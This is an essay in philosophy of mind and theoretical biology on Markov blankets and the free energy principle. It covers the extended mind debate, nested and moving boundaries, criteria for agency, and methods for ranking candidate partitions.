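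Such a line can be in the wrong place. Some people with psychosis believe they control events they cannot influence, or deny that they performed their own actions. Yon and Corlett speculate that these patients may be less likely to test their beliefs by acting. They acknowledge that behaviour that looks exploratory could be random noise, and call for experiments to tell the two apart. A cognitive blanket would be a real feature of a person's mind, but it would not settle where the person ends, because we can call the patients mistaken only if we have some other way to tell what they control.

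### What survives if blankets are only descriptions?

Even if blankets are only tools of description, as the instrumentalist holds, they are not arbitrary. Once a modeller has fixed the variables, the inside and the amount of dependence to tolerate, measurement can show whether a proposed blanket works. Pearson, for example, found that a thick band screened off a chemical spot better than a thin edge, and that result holds whether or not the band is a part of nature.

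The central theorem of the free energy principle also holds if the modeller chooses the boundary, because it applies only to systems that somebody has already described as having a blanket of the right kind. Nested blankets become easier to accept, since a doctor can use one model for a liver cell and another for the liver without deciding which is the true unit. Experiments on causes give the same results however we interpret the word "blanket". For example, when Friston disabled parts of the cluster in the soup, the cluster fell apart.

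If the modeller chooses the boundary, the claims about existence fail as stated. Kirchhoff and colleagues' statement that a cell ceases to exist when its blanket deteriorates would have to become a claim about the membrane, which biologists can defend without mentioning conditional independence. Friston's claim that anything that exists must have a blanket would become a claim about what we can usefully model. The remark that anything with a blanket is a rudimentary agent would mean only that somebody can describe it as one, which is also true of an engine with a governor.

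This kind of description also cannot settle a dispute about which of several overlapping systems acted. If a court has to decide whether a firm or one of its employees made a promise, it looks at who had the authority to make it. Learning that the firm and the employee each have a Markov blanket would not help.

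## Is it a problem for a theory of mind if one mind has several boundaries?

Otto, a character in a thought experiment, has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in it. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he opened the notebook, just as other people believe many things that they aren't thinking about. If so, the notebook is part of Otto's mind.

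According to this extended mind thesis, tools can be part of the mind, not just aids to thinking. Its opponents accept that an explanation of Otto's trip must mention the notebook, but deny that the notebook is part of what does the thinking. Clark and Chalmers reply with the parity principle: anything we would count as part of the mind if it were inside the head should also count when it is outside.

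A similar dispute concerns the body. Clark describes an experiment in which Botox injections stiffened people's faces and slowed their reading of emotional sentences. Facial movement might be part of understanding such a sentence or only an input to it, and the slower reading is consistent with both views.

According to Facchin's *Extended predictive minds*, the original debate ended in a stalemate, and Markov blankets seemed to offer a way to settle it. If the free energy principle gives every living system a boundary, researchers could find the mind's blanket and check whether the notebook lies inside it, without first agreeing on a definition of the mental. Both sides tried this and reached opposite conclusions.

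### Hohwy's sealed brain

Jakob Hohwy, a philosopher at Monash University, argues for a boundary around the nervous system in *The self-evidencing brain* (2016). In one of his examples, a burglar would explain a footprint in the snow outside a window, and the footprint is the evidence for the burglar. This circularity is harmless until somebody suggests that hoaxers made the footprint. Resolving that doubt takes independent evidence, because the support for the burglar hypothesis comes from the footprint itself.

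Hohwy thinks the brain is always in this position. It predicts its sensory input, and successful predictions are evidence for the model that produced them. But sensory input is all the evidence the brain has, so it must infer the causes of that input. Hohwy calls the line between the evidence and its hidden causes an evidentiary boundary, and identifies it with a Markov blanket.

Hohwy locates this boundary using an empirical theory of movement. According to the theory, the brain moves the body by predicting the signals it will receive from the muscles and joints, and reflexes then make the predictions come true. Hohwy concludes that the mind begins at the sensory receptors and ends where the brain delivers these predictions, mainly in the spinal cord, so the notebook and most of the body are outside the mind.

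Hohwy accepts that there are other blankets. He ranks the systems inside them by how well they keep returning to a limited set of states in the long run. A person who shoots a tiger uses the gun to reduce prediction error, but only briefly. He thinks the nervous system probably does best over a lifetime, though in another passage he ranks the whole unextended organism first.

The footprint argument shows that a system can reach the world only through its own evidence, but it doesn't establish which system is doing the inferring. A brain with a notebook would be as limited in this way as a brain alone. Clark adds that a brain in a vat, fed false sensations, could not detect the deception but would still solve problems by counting on its apparent fingers and posting notes around its apparent office. A system can therefore be sealed off in Hohwy's sense and still rely on things outside the brain.

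### Clark's moving boundaries

Clark (2017), in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, argues that a living thing has more than one boundary and that these boundaries can move. Which of its nested blankets we emphasise depends on what we want to explain.

Hohwy doubted that a notebook plays any part in minimising prediction error. Clark asks us to imagine aliens whose brains store some memories as inert images. The aliens have to interpret an image when they retrieve it, much as they interpret what they see, but we would still count the images as part of their memory. Similarly, some birds swallow stones that grind their food. The stones are inert, but they help the bird digest and so stay alive, so a part of a system need not do by itself what the whole system does.

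Hohwy also objects that Otto's notebook would be both outside the boundary, as an object his brain represents, and inside it, as part of his mind. There would then be two overlapping agents centred on one organism, which Hohwy finds unattractive. Clark answers with the example of spectacles, which help to supply the wearer's evidence while in use but are outside the boundary once lost. He concludes that an agent is a process that keeps rebuilding its own boundaries.

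A boundary that moves over time answers only part of the objection. It allows spectacles to be inside the boundary at one time and outside it at another. But while Otto reads his notebook, it is both something he sees and, on Clark's view, part of his memory. The two overlapping systems exist at the same moment, so moving the boundary does not remove either of them.

A related puzzle is how a brain selects the right tool at the right time. *Extending the Predictive Mind* (2022) appeals to the prediction errors that would result under different scenarios. On this account, Otto reaches for the notebook when he expects it to leave him less uncertain than guessing would. That may well explain why people use notebooks, but Hohwy could accept it too, since a brain can choose a tool without the tool becoming part of the mind.

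### Boundaries chosen for a purpose

Ramstead, Kirchhoff, Constant and Friston develop Clark's pluralism in *Multiscale integration*. They hold that no boundary of a living system is privileged, and that which one is relevant depends on the phenomenon and on what researchers want to explain. They still consider some boundaries more useful than others, and they expect that some explanations will have to put the brain first.

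They illustrate this with body temperature. When a person's temperature departs from about 36.5 degrees, sensory cells in the skin respond, hairs rise and the body shivers. Culture also helps regulate temperature, as when Bedouins wear robes against the desert heat. A physiologist studying the skin cells and an anthropologist studying the robes need different boundaries, and neither has to prove the other wrong.

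*Multiscale integration* also agrees with Hohwy that internal states are sealed off, but only at a given scale. A nerve cell sealed off by its own blanket still belongs to an organism that acts as a whole. This is a good reply to the view that a boundary around the brain excludes larger ones, but it doesn't settle whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind or only useful to it.

### Facchin's clothes and livers

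Facchin favours the extended mind thesis but thinks both sides of the debate should stop using blankets to argue about it. He grants, for the sake of argument, that blankets are real boundaries and not just features of models. If the relevant blanket is the organism's edge, then treating it as the mind's edge assumes an answer to the question in dispute. If there are many nested blankets, we need a further rule to pick out the mind's, and that rule, rather than the blankets, settles the dispute.

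Facchin argues that explanatory interest cannot be the rule, because the extended mind thesis is a claim about what minds consist of. Studying only the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, does not make the hippocampus the whole mind.

Facchin then tests the long-run rule. Michael Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein use much the same rule as Hohwy to reach the opposite conclusion, since Otto uses his notebook regularly. But people also regularly wear clothes, which keep their temperature in the normal range, so the rule would make clothes part of the mind. When a reviewer objected that people change their clothes, Facchin replied that most people keep the same liver for life, which also helps regulate their temperature.

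The rule can also exclude too much. Suppose surgeons remove a damaged region from a child's brain, and the child recovers and lives to old age. The region was surely part of the child's mind before the operation, but it contributed nothing for most of the person's life. Facchin notes that we don't ask how long a piece of brain will last before we count it as part of a mind, so by the parity principle we shouldn't ask this about a notebook either.

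Whether the liver is a counterexample depends on what "cognition" means. *Multiscale integration* uses the word for whatever a living system does to avoid surprising states, and on that definition a liver might qualify. Facchin holds that a part of the mind must do something with information, such as store, process or respond to it, and he thinks clothes and livers do not qualify. Identifying a Markov blanket does not show which definition is right.

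His argument about explanatory interests has a similar limit, because it assumes that there is one fact about what a mind consists of. A thorough pluralist could deny this and say that "mind" covers several overlapping systems, but would then have to give up both the claim that Otto's mind *really* includes the notebook and Hohwy's claim that it really doesn't.

Facchin's last argument is that blankets make the dispute trivial. If "internal" means "inside the mind's blanket", then every part of the mind is internal by definition, and even Clark becomes an internalist. This argument seems less damaging than the others, because the two sides can still disagree about whether the notebook is inside the blanket.

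### The water boatman

The water boatman is an insect that breathes under water from a bubble of air, which it traps with tiny hairs on its abdomen. As the insect uses up oxygen, more enters the bubble from the surrounding water, so the supply could last indefinitely.

Kirchhoff and colleagues use the water boatman to show that a blanket can extend beyond the skin, but they are not clear about where the insect's bubble belongs. They first say that the insect's *internal* states include parts of the environment, then describe the bubble as part of its *blanket*. Both descriptions raise difficulties under Friston's rules. The insect lowers the bubble's oxygen level and the water raises it, but a single blanket variable is not supposed to receive influence from both sides. If the bubble is internal, the water must not act on it directly, so something else has to serve as the blanket, perhaps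 the bubble's surface together with the thin layer of water touching it.

For most purposes, a biologist can choose either version. It makes sense to count the bubble as part of the system when predicting how long the insect can stay under water, and as part of the surroundings when studying how oxygen passes from the bubble into the insect.

The case is weaker evidence about minds. The bubble helps to keep the insect alive, but nobody has shown that it stores or processes information for the insect. Under the long-run rule, the bubble might still count as part of the insect's mind, which is the same objection Facchin raises about clothes. Hohwy's boundary around the nervous system excludes the bubble, but it also excludes the legs and the gut. Clark can accept all this because he holds that the boundaries of metabolism and thinking need not coincide. But then a metabolism that extends beyond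 the skin is no reason to think that a mind does.

### The caterpillar

Clark sees metamorphosis as a puzzle for Hohwy's picture of an agent as a system that keeps gathering evidence for its own existence. A caterpillar crawls, eats leaves and does not mate. Inside the pupa, most of its body breaks down into undifferentiated cells, and the butterfly that emerges flies, drinks nectar and mates. The animal has survived, even though it has stopped doing what made it a caterpillar.

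Clark responds by identifying the agent with the insect's whole life cycle. Genes control the change, and biologists can block them so that the caterpillar never becomes a pupa. The breakdown is therefore a normal part of the insect's development, unlike being eaten by a bird. Clark thinks humans are also "mentally metamorphic", because learning to use notebooks and other tools changes what their minds consist of. He expects Hohwy to object that genes do not prescribe a smartphone, and replies that the capacity to learn is itself part of our biological and cultural inheritance.

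The life cycle is a sensible unit, but the long-run rule does not clearly select it. An individual insect goes through each stage once, while its lineage repeats the cycle of egg, caterpillar, pupa and butterfly. If the agent is whatever best returns to a limited set of states, the lineage seems to fit better than the insect. Clark therefore needs a reason to start a new agent with each egg, and the continuity of the process does not provide one, since each egg came from an earlier butterfly.

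The caterpillar example also supports only half of Clark's claim. It shows that a boundary can change over time, but not that a mind has several boundaries at once, which is what Otto's case requires. The caterpillar's boundary in May and the butterfly's in July don't conflict, because they apply at different times.

### Does a blanket make itself?

A living cell makes the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this kind of self-production autopoiesis, and it became a starting point for the enactive approach, which explains minds through the activity by which living things maintain themselves. A central idea in this approach is *operational closure*. A network of processes is operationally closed if each process depends on at least one other in the network and helps make at least one other possible. For example, each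 reaction in a set of chemical reactions may need a catalyst that the others produce. The network can still take in food and energy from outside.

Kirchhoff and colleagues present the Markov blanket as a statistical formulation of operational closure, as does *Multiscale integration*. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, in *Laying down a forking path* (2022), object that this confuses two things. Autopoiesis requires a network of processes to regenerate itself and set itself apart from its surroundings, while a blanket requires only conditional independence.

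An example from Kirchhoff and colleagues' own paper shows the gap. A gas sits in a container surrounded by a heat bath, and they treat the container as the blanket. But the gas did not make its container and doesn't repair it, whereas a cell makes its own membrane and falls apart if it stops.

Di Paolo and colleagues trace a similar ambiguity to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. In 1962, Ashby suggested letting a large system with fixed laws run until it settled down, then dividing what was left in two and calling one part "organism" and the other "environment". The "organism" would prove very good at surviving disturbances from the "environment". Di Paolo and colleagues point out that this leaves unclear whether there is a real organism or only a line an observer drew, and they think Friston's argument has the same problem.

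They also object to the assumption of a steady state. In their view, a living thing has a history in which the relevant variables, and even the laws that govern its behaviour, can change. For example, a list of variables that describes how a caterpillar crawls leaves out the wings it will later grow.

Defenders had already answered part of the objection. *Multiscale integration* calls a living system's boundary an achievement that the system has to maintain by acting. This is true of cells, but it is an extra fact about them that is not part of the definition of a blanket. In *Between pebbles and organisms*, Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021) set out to build autonomy into the Markov blanket. Di Paolo and colleagues cite this paper as an example of using enactive ideas to fill gaps in the free energy principle, so it partly concedes their point.

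Path blankets are another reply, because they do not assume a steady state. They don't help with self-production, however, because a container can separate a gas's history from that of its surroundings even though the gas did not make the container. Di Paolo and colleagues criticize only the principle as it stood in 2022 and leave open whether a later version could meet their criticism.

Requiring self-production would rule out the gas but still leave more than one boundary, because a cell in Otto's body produces itself and so does the body. *Multiscale integration* notes that enactivists also allow closed networks to include processes outside the nervous system, so closure does not automatically favour Hohwy's boundary.

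### When several boundaries become a problem

Having several boundaries can be harmless, because different descriptions serve different purposes and can all be true. The water boatman has more oxygen if we count its bubble than if we don't, and the two answers don't conflict once we say which supply we mean. Having several boundaries becomes a problem when they imply incompatible answers to the same question, such as who perceives something, who wants it or who is responsible for it.

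Suppose a neighbour changes the museum's address in Otto's notebook as a joke:

| Question | Notebook outside the mind | Notebook inside the mind |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Otto go? | to the wrong street | to the wrong street |
| Did Otto know the address before the joke? | no, only where to look it up | yes |
| What did the neighbour do? | gave him false information | altered his memory |

Either boundary will do for predicting where Otto goes. The other two questions are harder, because the answers conflict.

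We could try to remove the conflict by saying that Otto without his notebook and Otto with it are two subjects, and that the first did not know the address but the second did. Both statements could then be true, just as a liver and one of its cells can have different sizes. But this is the proliferation of agents that Hohwy warned about, and it has odd results, such as two subjects being in pain when Otto has toothache.

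Explanatory interests will not settle such questions either. If the law punished tampering with a person's memory more severely than lying, a court would have to decide which of the two the neighbour had done. The prosecutor and the neighbour would each have reasons to draw the boundary in a different place, and the court could not accept both.

Having several boundaries is therefore a problem for a theory that counts a subject for every blanket, but not for one that uses boundaries to organise explanations, which is most of what *Multiscale integration* proposes. Clark's appeal to explanatory purposes works well for choosing between a liver and a liver cell, but it does not settle whether Otto knew the address. Hohwy's ranking is at least meant to pick out one subject, though his long-run rule has trouble with clothes, livers and caterpillars.

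## Which systems with blankets are agents?

Huygens found that two pendulum clocks on a shared beam fall into step. The beam links the clocks, and clamping it removes the link. Kirchhoff and colleagues treat the beam as a Markov blanket between them. Once the clocks swing together, the motion of one is good evidence about the motion of the other, so the free energy principle allows us to describe each clock as inferring the other's motion.

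Kirchhoff and colleagues raise the example of clocks as an objection to their own account. A theory on which clocks perform inference might apply to everything and therefore explain nothing. They conclude that having a blanket is not enough to make a system autonomous.

The beam between the clocks is not a clean blanket, because both clocks push it, and a path blanket needs two layers where influence runs both ways. The worry that blankets are too broad a criterion for agency remains, though, since many other lifeless things have good blankets.

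### Mere and adaptive active inference

Kirchhoff and colleagues call what the clocks do *mere* active inference. A clock's next movement depends only on the present state of the clock and the beam, and the clock cannot change how it relates to its surroundings. A system capable of *adaptive* active inference models the future consequences of different actions and selects the action with the lowest expected free energy. If pendulums could do this, they would jump from beam to beam, looking for one whose tiny movements revealed another pendulum.

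Expected free energy scores a possible action by its likely results, and a lower score is better. The score is the expected surprisal of the sensations that follow the action, minus the information the action is expected to provide. A sensation has high surprisal if it is rare for that kind of system, so the conditions a system normally experiences also serve as the ones it prefers.

Suppose a bird normally finds food on nine visits out of ten. The surprisal is then 0.11 (−ln 0.9) when it finds food and 2.30 (−ln 0.1) when it doesn't. The bird can visit a familiar tree, which has fruit on half of all days at random, or a new tree, which is equally likely to be always in fruit or always bare. The expected surprisal is 1.20 for both. But a visit to the new tree also reveals which kind of tree it is, an information gain of 0.69 (ln 2). A visit to the familiar tree brings no such gain, because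 the bird already knows what kind it is. Subtracting the information gain from the expected surprisal gives an expected free energy of 1.20 for the familiar tree and 0.51 for the new one, so a bird that minimises expected free energy will explore the new tree.

Kirchhoff and colleagues give the example of a non-swimming animal on a riverbank. If it has no expectations about water, it is drawn to jump in to find out what happens, and it drowns. After some generations of natural selection, its relatives are born expecting that creatures like them are not found in water, so they stay away from it.

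The example is less convincing than it seems, because animals born with an aversion to riverbanks would behave the same way without modelling the future. Kirchhoff and colleagues also suggest that the eventual aim of adaptive inference is to become like a clock, in a world so predictable that nothing remains to be decided. They cite the sea squirt, which digests its own brain after attaching to a suitable spot. But they also hold that living systems are adaptive, and a settled sea squirt is still alive, so either it is an exception or a system needs very little look-ahead to count as adaptive.

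### Strange particles

In their work on path blankets, Friston and colleagues classify systems by how their parts are connected and by their noise. A particle, meaning a blanket and its inside, is *inert* if it has no active states. An outside observer could not tell whether the inside of an inert particle infers anything, so Friston and colleagues restrict claims about minds to *active* particles.

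An active particle is *conservative* if the random fluctuations in its own states are negligible, which may be true of something large enough for them to average out. Friston and colleagues show that one can describe the most likely behaviour of such a particle as lowering expected free energy. They also allow that all macroscopic particles might count as conservative. If so, the same description applies to clocks, which are large and have active states. Distinguishing animals from clocks then requires the stronger claim that an animal contains a model of alternative futures and uses it to choose.

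A conservative particle is *strange* if its active states do not directly influence its internal states. The internal states can then register the particle's actions only through the effects of those actions on its senses. Under a further condition, the internal states encode a belief about the particle's own actions as well as about the world. Ramstead and colleagues use "belief" to mean a probability distribution, not an opinion that could be true or false.

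Friston and colleagues illustrate this with a fish. An observer sees the fish hunting for food, but in their description the fish believes only that the water carries it towards food, and its movements make that belief come true. They call this planning because the internal states settle on a likely course of action, which the active states then carry out.

The wiring condition is easy to meet. A thermostat meets it if its heater affects the control circuit only by warming the room, which warms the sensor. The further condition is that different sensory histories lead to different internal histories. A simple on–off switch fails it, because many temperature histories produce the same pattern of switching, but a thermostat with a continuous control signal might pass. Friston and colleagues grant thermostats a weak sort of sentient behaviour, and deliberately leave open how far ahead a particle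 must look. Their examples range from chemotaxis, in which cells move towards or away from chemicals almost by reflex, to curiosity.

### Metacognitive particles

The fish in this example has beliefs about its movements but none about its own internal states, so it cannot represent those states as the cause of its movements. Da Costa and Sandved-Smith (2024), in *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles*, proposed a particle that has beliefs about its own beliefs. They divide the internal states of a strange particle into a higher and a lower set, and the lower set can affect the higher one only through the blanket. The higher set then encodes a belief about the lower set, which itself encodes beliefs.

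Their longer paper, *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, calls this passive metacognition and gives the example of a person who notices with surprise that they can no longer taste their coffee. The paper also distinguishes particles from *cognitive* particles, two ideas that earlier work had combined. A particle needs only a blanket that lasts for some period, while a cognitive particle also has internal states that track what lies outside.

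Active metacognition requires a second blanket inside the first. The inner system senses the outer system's internal states and can act on them, for example by changing the confidence they assign to a signal. It can also encode a joint belief about how those internal states and the particle's outward actions vary together. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* identifies this belief with the sense of agency and measures its strength by mutual information.

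| Class | What it adds to having a blanket |
|---|---|
| cognitive | internal states that track the outside |
| active | states through which the inside affects the outside |
| conservative | negligible noise in an active particle's own states |
| strange | internal states that must infer the particle's own actions |
| passively metacognitive | beliefs about some of its own beliefs |
| actively metacognitive | an inner blanket, and the ability to alter its own beliefs |

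The metacognitive classes remain largely theoretical. The 2024 paper leaves the exact conditions for such beliefs, and simulations of them, to later work. It does predict that the proposed measure of agency will correlate with people's behavior in an experiment where they try to work out which of several moving squares they control.

### A cell and a person

A swimming bacterium such as *E. coli* compares the sugar level around it with the level a few seconds earlier, and changes direction more often when the level is falling. This behavior, called chemotaxis, requires a short memory but no obvious model of the future. Kirchhoff and colleagues would still count the bacterium as adaptive because it is alive, whereas Friston and colleagues put chemotaxis at the reflex-like end of their range.

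Whether the bacterium counts as strange depends on which variables a biologist records. Its flagella, the filaments that propel it, affect its signalling proteins mainly by moving the cell into different water, as the definition requires. But protons turn the flagella as they flow into the cell. If the biologist records protons too, the cell's actions directly affect one of the recorded internal variables, so the bacterium no longer counts as strange.

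A person clearly passes the look-ahead test, since people compare routes before they set out. But a person's whole body fails the test for strangeness, because running heats the blood directly. The brain learns about running mainly through the senses and the blood, both outside it. This test therefore seems to favour a boundary close to Hohwy's, around the nervous system, over one at the skin.

People can also judge whether they caused a movement, and metacognitive particles are meant to model this kind of ability. But nobody has shown that a brain contains the inner blanket that an active metacognitive particle requires.

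### Simulated groups

Groups are harder to judge, because the members may look ahead even if the group does not. Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, simulated a group and tried to infer its model from its behaviour. The group played a three-armed bandit, a gambling machine with three levers. One lever produced the preferred outcome with probability 0.8, and each of the other two with probability 0.2.

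Waade and colleagues arranged the group's blanket by hand. A sensory agent passed each outcome to 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal agents, which each used active inference to vote for a lever. An active agent then picked each lever with probability proportional to its votes. The internal agents planned two moves ahead and already knew the odds, so they had nothing to learn.

To describe the group as one player, Waade and colleagues used the same type of model that they had given each voter. They estimated one number from the group's choices, its action precision. A player with a precision of zero chooses at random, and one with a high precision almost always picks the best lever. They first checked the method on single agents whose precision they knew, and found that it worked well for values between 0 and 1. They then ran the group in four versions:

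| Version | Estimated precision of the group |
|---|---|
| identical voters | the same as the voters' |
| voters with different precisions | rose with the voters' average, but more slowly |
| the lever with most votes always won | much higher, especially with many voters |
| voters with different preferences | much lower |

The third result reflects the law of large numbers. Suppose each voter picks the best lever half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. If the group chooses each lever with a probability equal to its share of the votes, it also picks the best lever half the time. But if the lever with the most votes always wins, a group of 100 picks the best one more than 99 per cent of the time, so a group can be far more consistent than any of its members.

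Waade and colleagues measured the precision but chose the rest of the group's model, including its preferences and its ability to plan. They did not compare this model with other types. They acknowledge that infinitely many models are possible, and that a group need not have a suitable model of its environment.

The bandit task also gives little evidence that the group looks ahead. The odds never changed and the voters already knew them, so a loaded three-sided die could have produced the same pattern of choices. In the version with conflicting preferences, the fitted model represents the group as a single player with clear preferences who chooses erratically, when in fact its members wanted different things. Waade and colleagues note that a player with no preference at all would look much the same as one with very low precision.

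An earlier study derived the group's model mathematically instead of fitting it. Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, examined the claim that a group of Bayesian agents *necessarily* forms a higher-level Bayesian agent. Each of their agents is either up or down and can see only its neighbours. It infers a hidden average state from them, then goes up with the probability it assigns to that average being up. With no initial bias and a sensory precision of 0.5, an agent that sees three neighbours up and one down goes up with a probability of

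1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88.

Physicists also use this rule to simulate a spin glass, a type of model that includes the Ising model, so the agents together sample from the spin glass's long-run distribution. If an experimenter holds some agents fixed to represent data, the rest sample from the Bayesian posterior given those data. The group as a whole therefore performs inference, even though each agent considers only its neighbours.

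However, Heins and colleagues designed the agents to produce this match and call it "very fragile". It breaks if all the agents update at once instead of taking turns. The result proves that such groups are possible but doesn't support the word "necessarily". The group also has no environment to act on, so it could not pass a test for adaptive inference.

The simulated fish school in Heins's 2026 study does have an environment. Larger schools spent more of their time in the dark water they prefer, and this advantage was weaker when the fish neither aligned with nor approached one another. Heins shows that, under certain conditions, a school choosing its direction by expected free energy would head towards darkness and give less weight to directions it was unsure about. But the calculation covers only one step ahead and leaves out information the school might gather later. No one has tested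 whether real or simulated schools choose this way.

### Is only one agent left?

The stricter tests exclude the clocks but don't leave a unique agent. In the bandit simulation, each of the 100 voters plans ahead, and so does the model fitted to the group, which gives 101 candidate agents. The same overlap occurs in any group that meets de Vries's conditions for a collective blanket, because the mathematics of a single agent then applies to the group as well as to its members.

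Human groups may pass the test more convincingly than the simulated ones. Suppose a town council commissions forecasts for two flood barriers, compares them and builds the barrier with the better forecast. If the comparison exists only in the council's papers and no councillor understands all of it, the look-ahead belongs to the group in a fairly literal sense. The councillors also look ahead as individuals, for instance to the next election.

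Requiring metacognition doesn't pick out a single agent either. An actively metacognitive particle contains an inner particle by definition. With two levels, only the outer particle has beliefs about its own beliefs, because the inner particle's beliefs are about the outer one. But *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* allows any finite number of levels, and with five levels, four of the nested particles are metacognitive.

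The look-ahead may be real, or it may be only part of the modeller's description. Friston and colleagues cite the complete class theorem: for any behaviour and any preferences, some set of prior beliefs makes the behaviour optimal. A modeller can therefore always find beliefs that make a system look rational. Friston and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether such a description fits what happens inside the system, because the blanket hides its internal states.

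That conclusion seems too strong, since they also point out that neuroscientists use invasive recordings to observe states inside the brain's blanket. Behaviour can provide evidence too. Suppose an animal usually crosses a river by a certain bridge, and one day it sees from a distance that the bridge has collapsed. If it immediately sets off for another crossing, a fixed habit of walking to the old bridge cannot explain its choice.

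Heins proposes a comparable test for groups, such as a school of fish. A researcher fixes a rule for reading a belief from the school's physical state. They read the belief, calculate how new evidence should change it, then let the school move and read the belief again. If the calculated and observed beliefs agree across many conditions, the school's own dynamics carry out the inference. To test for planning, the researcher would also have to find the alternatives the school was comparing and show that changing them changed its course.

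Nobody has yet run such a test on a group. Even if a group clearly passed, that would not show that its members aren't agents too. If the council and its councillors all turned out to plan, the natural conclusion would be that each councillor is an agent and that the council is another agent made up of them.

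## Does anything rank one blanket above the others?

Even if a town council and its councillors are all agents, one of their boundaries might be better than the others in a way that matters. To identify it, we would need a principle that compares blankets around different sets of internal states, because finding the smallest blanket around a given set does not help us choose between a councillor and the council.

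A useful ranking would also stay the same under harmless changes to the variables. Suppose we preferred the inside with the fewest boundary variables. In the chain of seven variables, {1, 2, 3} would rank above {3, 4, 5}, because its boundary is {4} and the other's is {2, 6}. But if we replaced variable 4 with three finer measurements that each affect variable 3, the boundary of {1, 2, 3} would have three members and {3, 4, 5} would rank higher, although nothing in the system had changed.

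Finally, we must be able to apply the principle without already knowing which system is the agent. The rule "choose the blanket around whatever has the goals" doesn't meet this requirement, because we would first need to know what has the goals.

### Simplicity as the extra principle

Beck and Ramstead grant that a blanket shows only a possible partition, and they propose Occam's razor as the extra principle for choosing among partitions. They look for the one that makes the dynamics of the whole system as simple as possible. Their example is the proton, which contains many smaller particles. Anyone who knows that these particles form a proton knows its charge and mass, and can predict how it will interact with other things without tracking the particles inside. In their view, a label like "proton" would be meaningless if it did not improve any prediction.

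Their method summarises the system with three groups of large-scale variables: *s* for the environment, *b* for the boundary and *z* for the inside of the object. Each group changes according to its own rule, plus noise:

next s = f(s, b)

next b = g(s, b, z)

next z = h(b, z)

Because *s* and *z* never influence each other directly, the large-scale variables have a path blanket by construction. The method then labels every measured part of the system at every moment, and the label determines whether *s*, *b* or *z* drives that part's readings. A label can change from environment to boundary, and from boundary to inside, but not directly from environment to inside. A grain of powder in a fuse therefore has to belong to the flame's boundary before it can belong to the flame.

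Parts with the same label can behave differently. Burnt and unburnt fuse are both labelled environment, but only the unburnt fuse contains fuel. The method therefore allows several "roles" under each label, and each role relates the large-scale variables to the readings in its own way.

Nobody supplies the labels, so the method has to estimate them together with everything else:

1. Estimate each part's labels over time, given the current estimate of *s*, *b* and *z*.
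2. Estimate *s*, *b* and *z* over time, given those labels.
3. Repeat these two steps, then adjust the rules of motion and the relations between variables and readings.
4. Start again with the adjusted model.

Beck and Ramstead ran their algorithm at least ten times per system, with 50 passes through the data in each run, and kept the run with the highest evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The evidence for a model is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over all possible parameter settings. This average penalises needless flexibility. If a coin lands heads five times in ten tosses, a model on which the coin is fair gives that exact sequence a probability of 1/1,024. A model on which the coin could have any bias, all equally likely, gives it 1/2,772, because most biases make that sequence much less likely. For a sequence with nine heads, the flexible model gives the higher probability,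 1/110 compared with 1/1,024. A partition likewise scores well if a model with few working parts accounts for the data.

The exact evidence is too hard to calculate, so the method uses a lower bound on its logarithm. This bound is negative variational free energy, and Beck and Ramstead stress that the free energy is the observer's, not the object's. The free energy principle is usually put as "things minimise surprise", whereas they claim that a good label minimises the surprise of the person who uses it.

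### Four tests

The first test was Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball strikes a row of hanging balls and the ball at the far end flies off. Beck and Ramstead simulated five balls and started with none, one, two or three of them pulled aside. An older method of Friston's, which uses the forces between parts and keeps the blanket fixed, always found a single object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were swinging. The new method commonly arrived at one of two partitions:

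| Partition | Ball swinging on the left | Ball swinging on the right | Still balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| most common | object | object | environment |
| second most common | environment | object | boundary |

In the most common partition of Newton's cradle, the object passes from one end to the other, although no single ball travels that far. Its boundary consists of balls that briefly gain speed in a collision, so most of the time the boundary contains no balls. In the other partition, two objects take turns moving, and the stationary balls carry momentum between them. Beck and Ramstead point out that people see the cradle both ways, as one pendulum or as two interacting sets of balls.

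For the burning fuse, they simulated 200 flames and recorded fuel, oxidiser and temperature at 200 places along the fuse. The method summarised the 600 readings from each moment with about six large-scale dimensions. It labelled the burning zone as the object, its front and back edges as the boundary, and the rest of the fuse as the environment. When a flame went out, the object disappeared. Some runs instead labelled the burnt stretch as the object and the hot zone as its boundary, but the first, more sensible partition had the highest ELBO.

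A stranger test used the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos in which a single point circles one centre for a while, then crosses over and circles another. The method labelled the point "object" near the left-hand centre, "environment" near the right-hand one and "boundary" while it crossed. Beck and Ramstead suggest that a single object is changing phase. This describes the path well, but the object and its environment never exist at the same time, so the boundary cannot be the edge of a thing.

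The last test used Particle Lenia, a simulation in which particles attract and repel each other until they form something like a cell. A membrane grows around a nucleus and later develops rotating arms that resemble flagella. Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects, and the method found five: the disordered initial state, the simple membrane, the membrane with arms, the loose nucleus and the tight nucleus. Two of the five are the same membrane at different times, and two are the same nucleus.

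The whole cell is not on the list because each particle has only one label at a time and so cannot belong to both the nucleus and the cell. To find out whether the cell is a better unit than its nucleus, someone would have to fit one model with the cell as a single object and another with its parts as separate objects, then compare their scores. Ranking nested blankets would require this kind of comparison, but Beck and Ramstead do not report one.

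### What the best score settles

The search reached two different partitions for the cradle, so it does not reliably end at one, but this doesn't show that the two are equally good. A search that starts at random points and only climbs may reach a broad, low peak more often than the highest one. Beck and Ramstead give no separate scores for the two partitions, so the one reached less often could have the higher score. The older method always gave the same answer, but that consistency doesn't count in its favour, because the answer was the same whether or not the balls were moving.

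If the scores did differ, a slightly better partition could look overwhelmingly better, because differences in log evidence add up over a recording. If one partition gains 0.01 at each of 800 moments, its total lead of 8 corresponds to odds of about 3,000 to 1, even though the two partitions predict any given moment almost equally well. Such odds are a reason to choose one description if we may use only one, but they do not make the other boundary false or useless.

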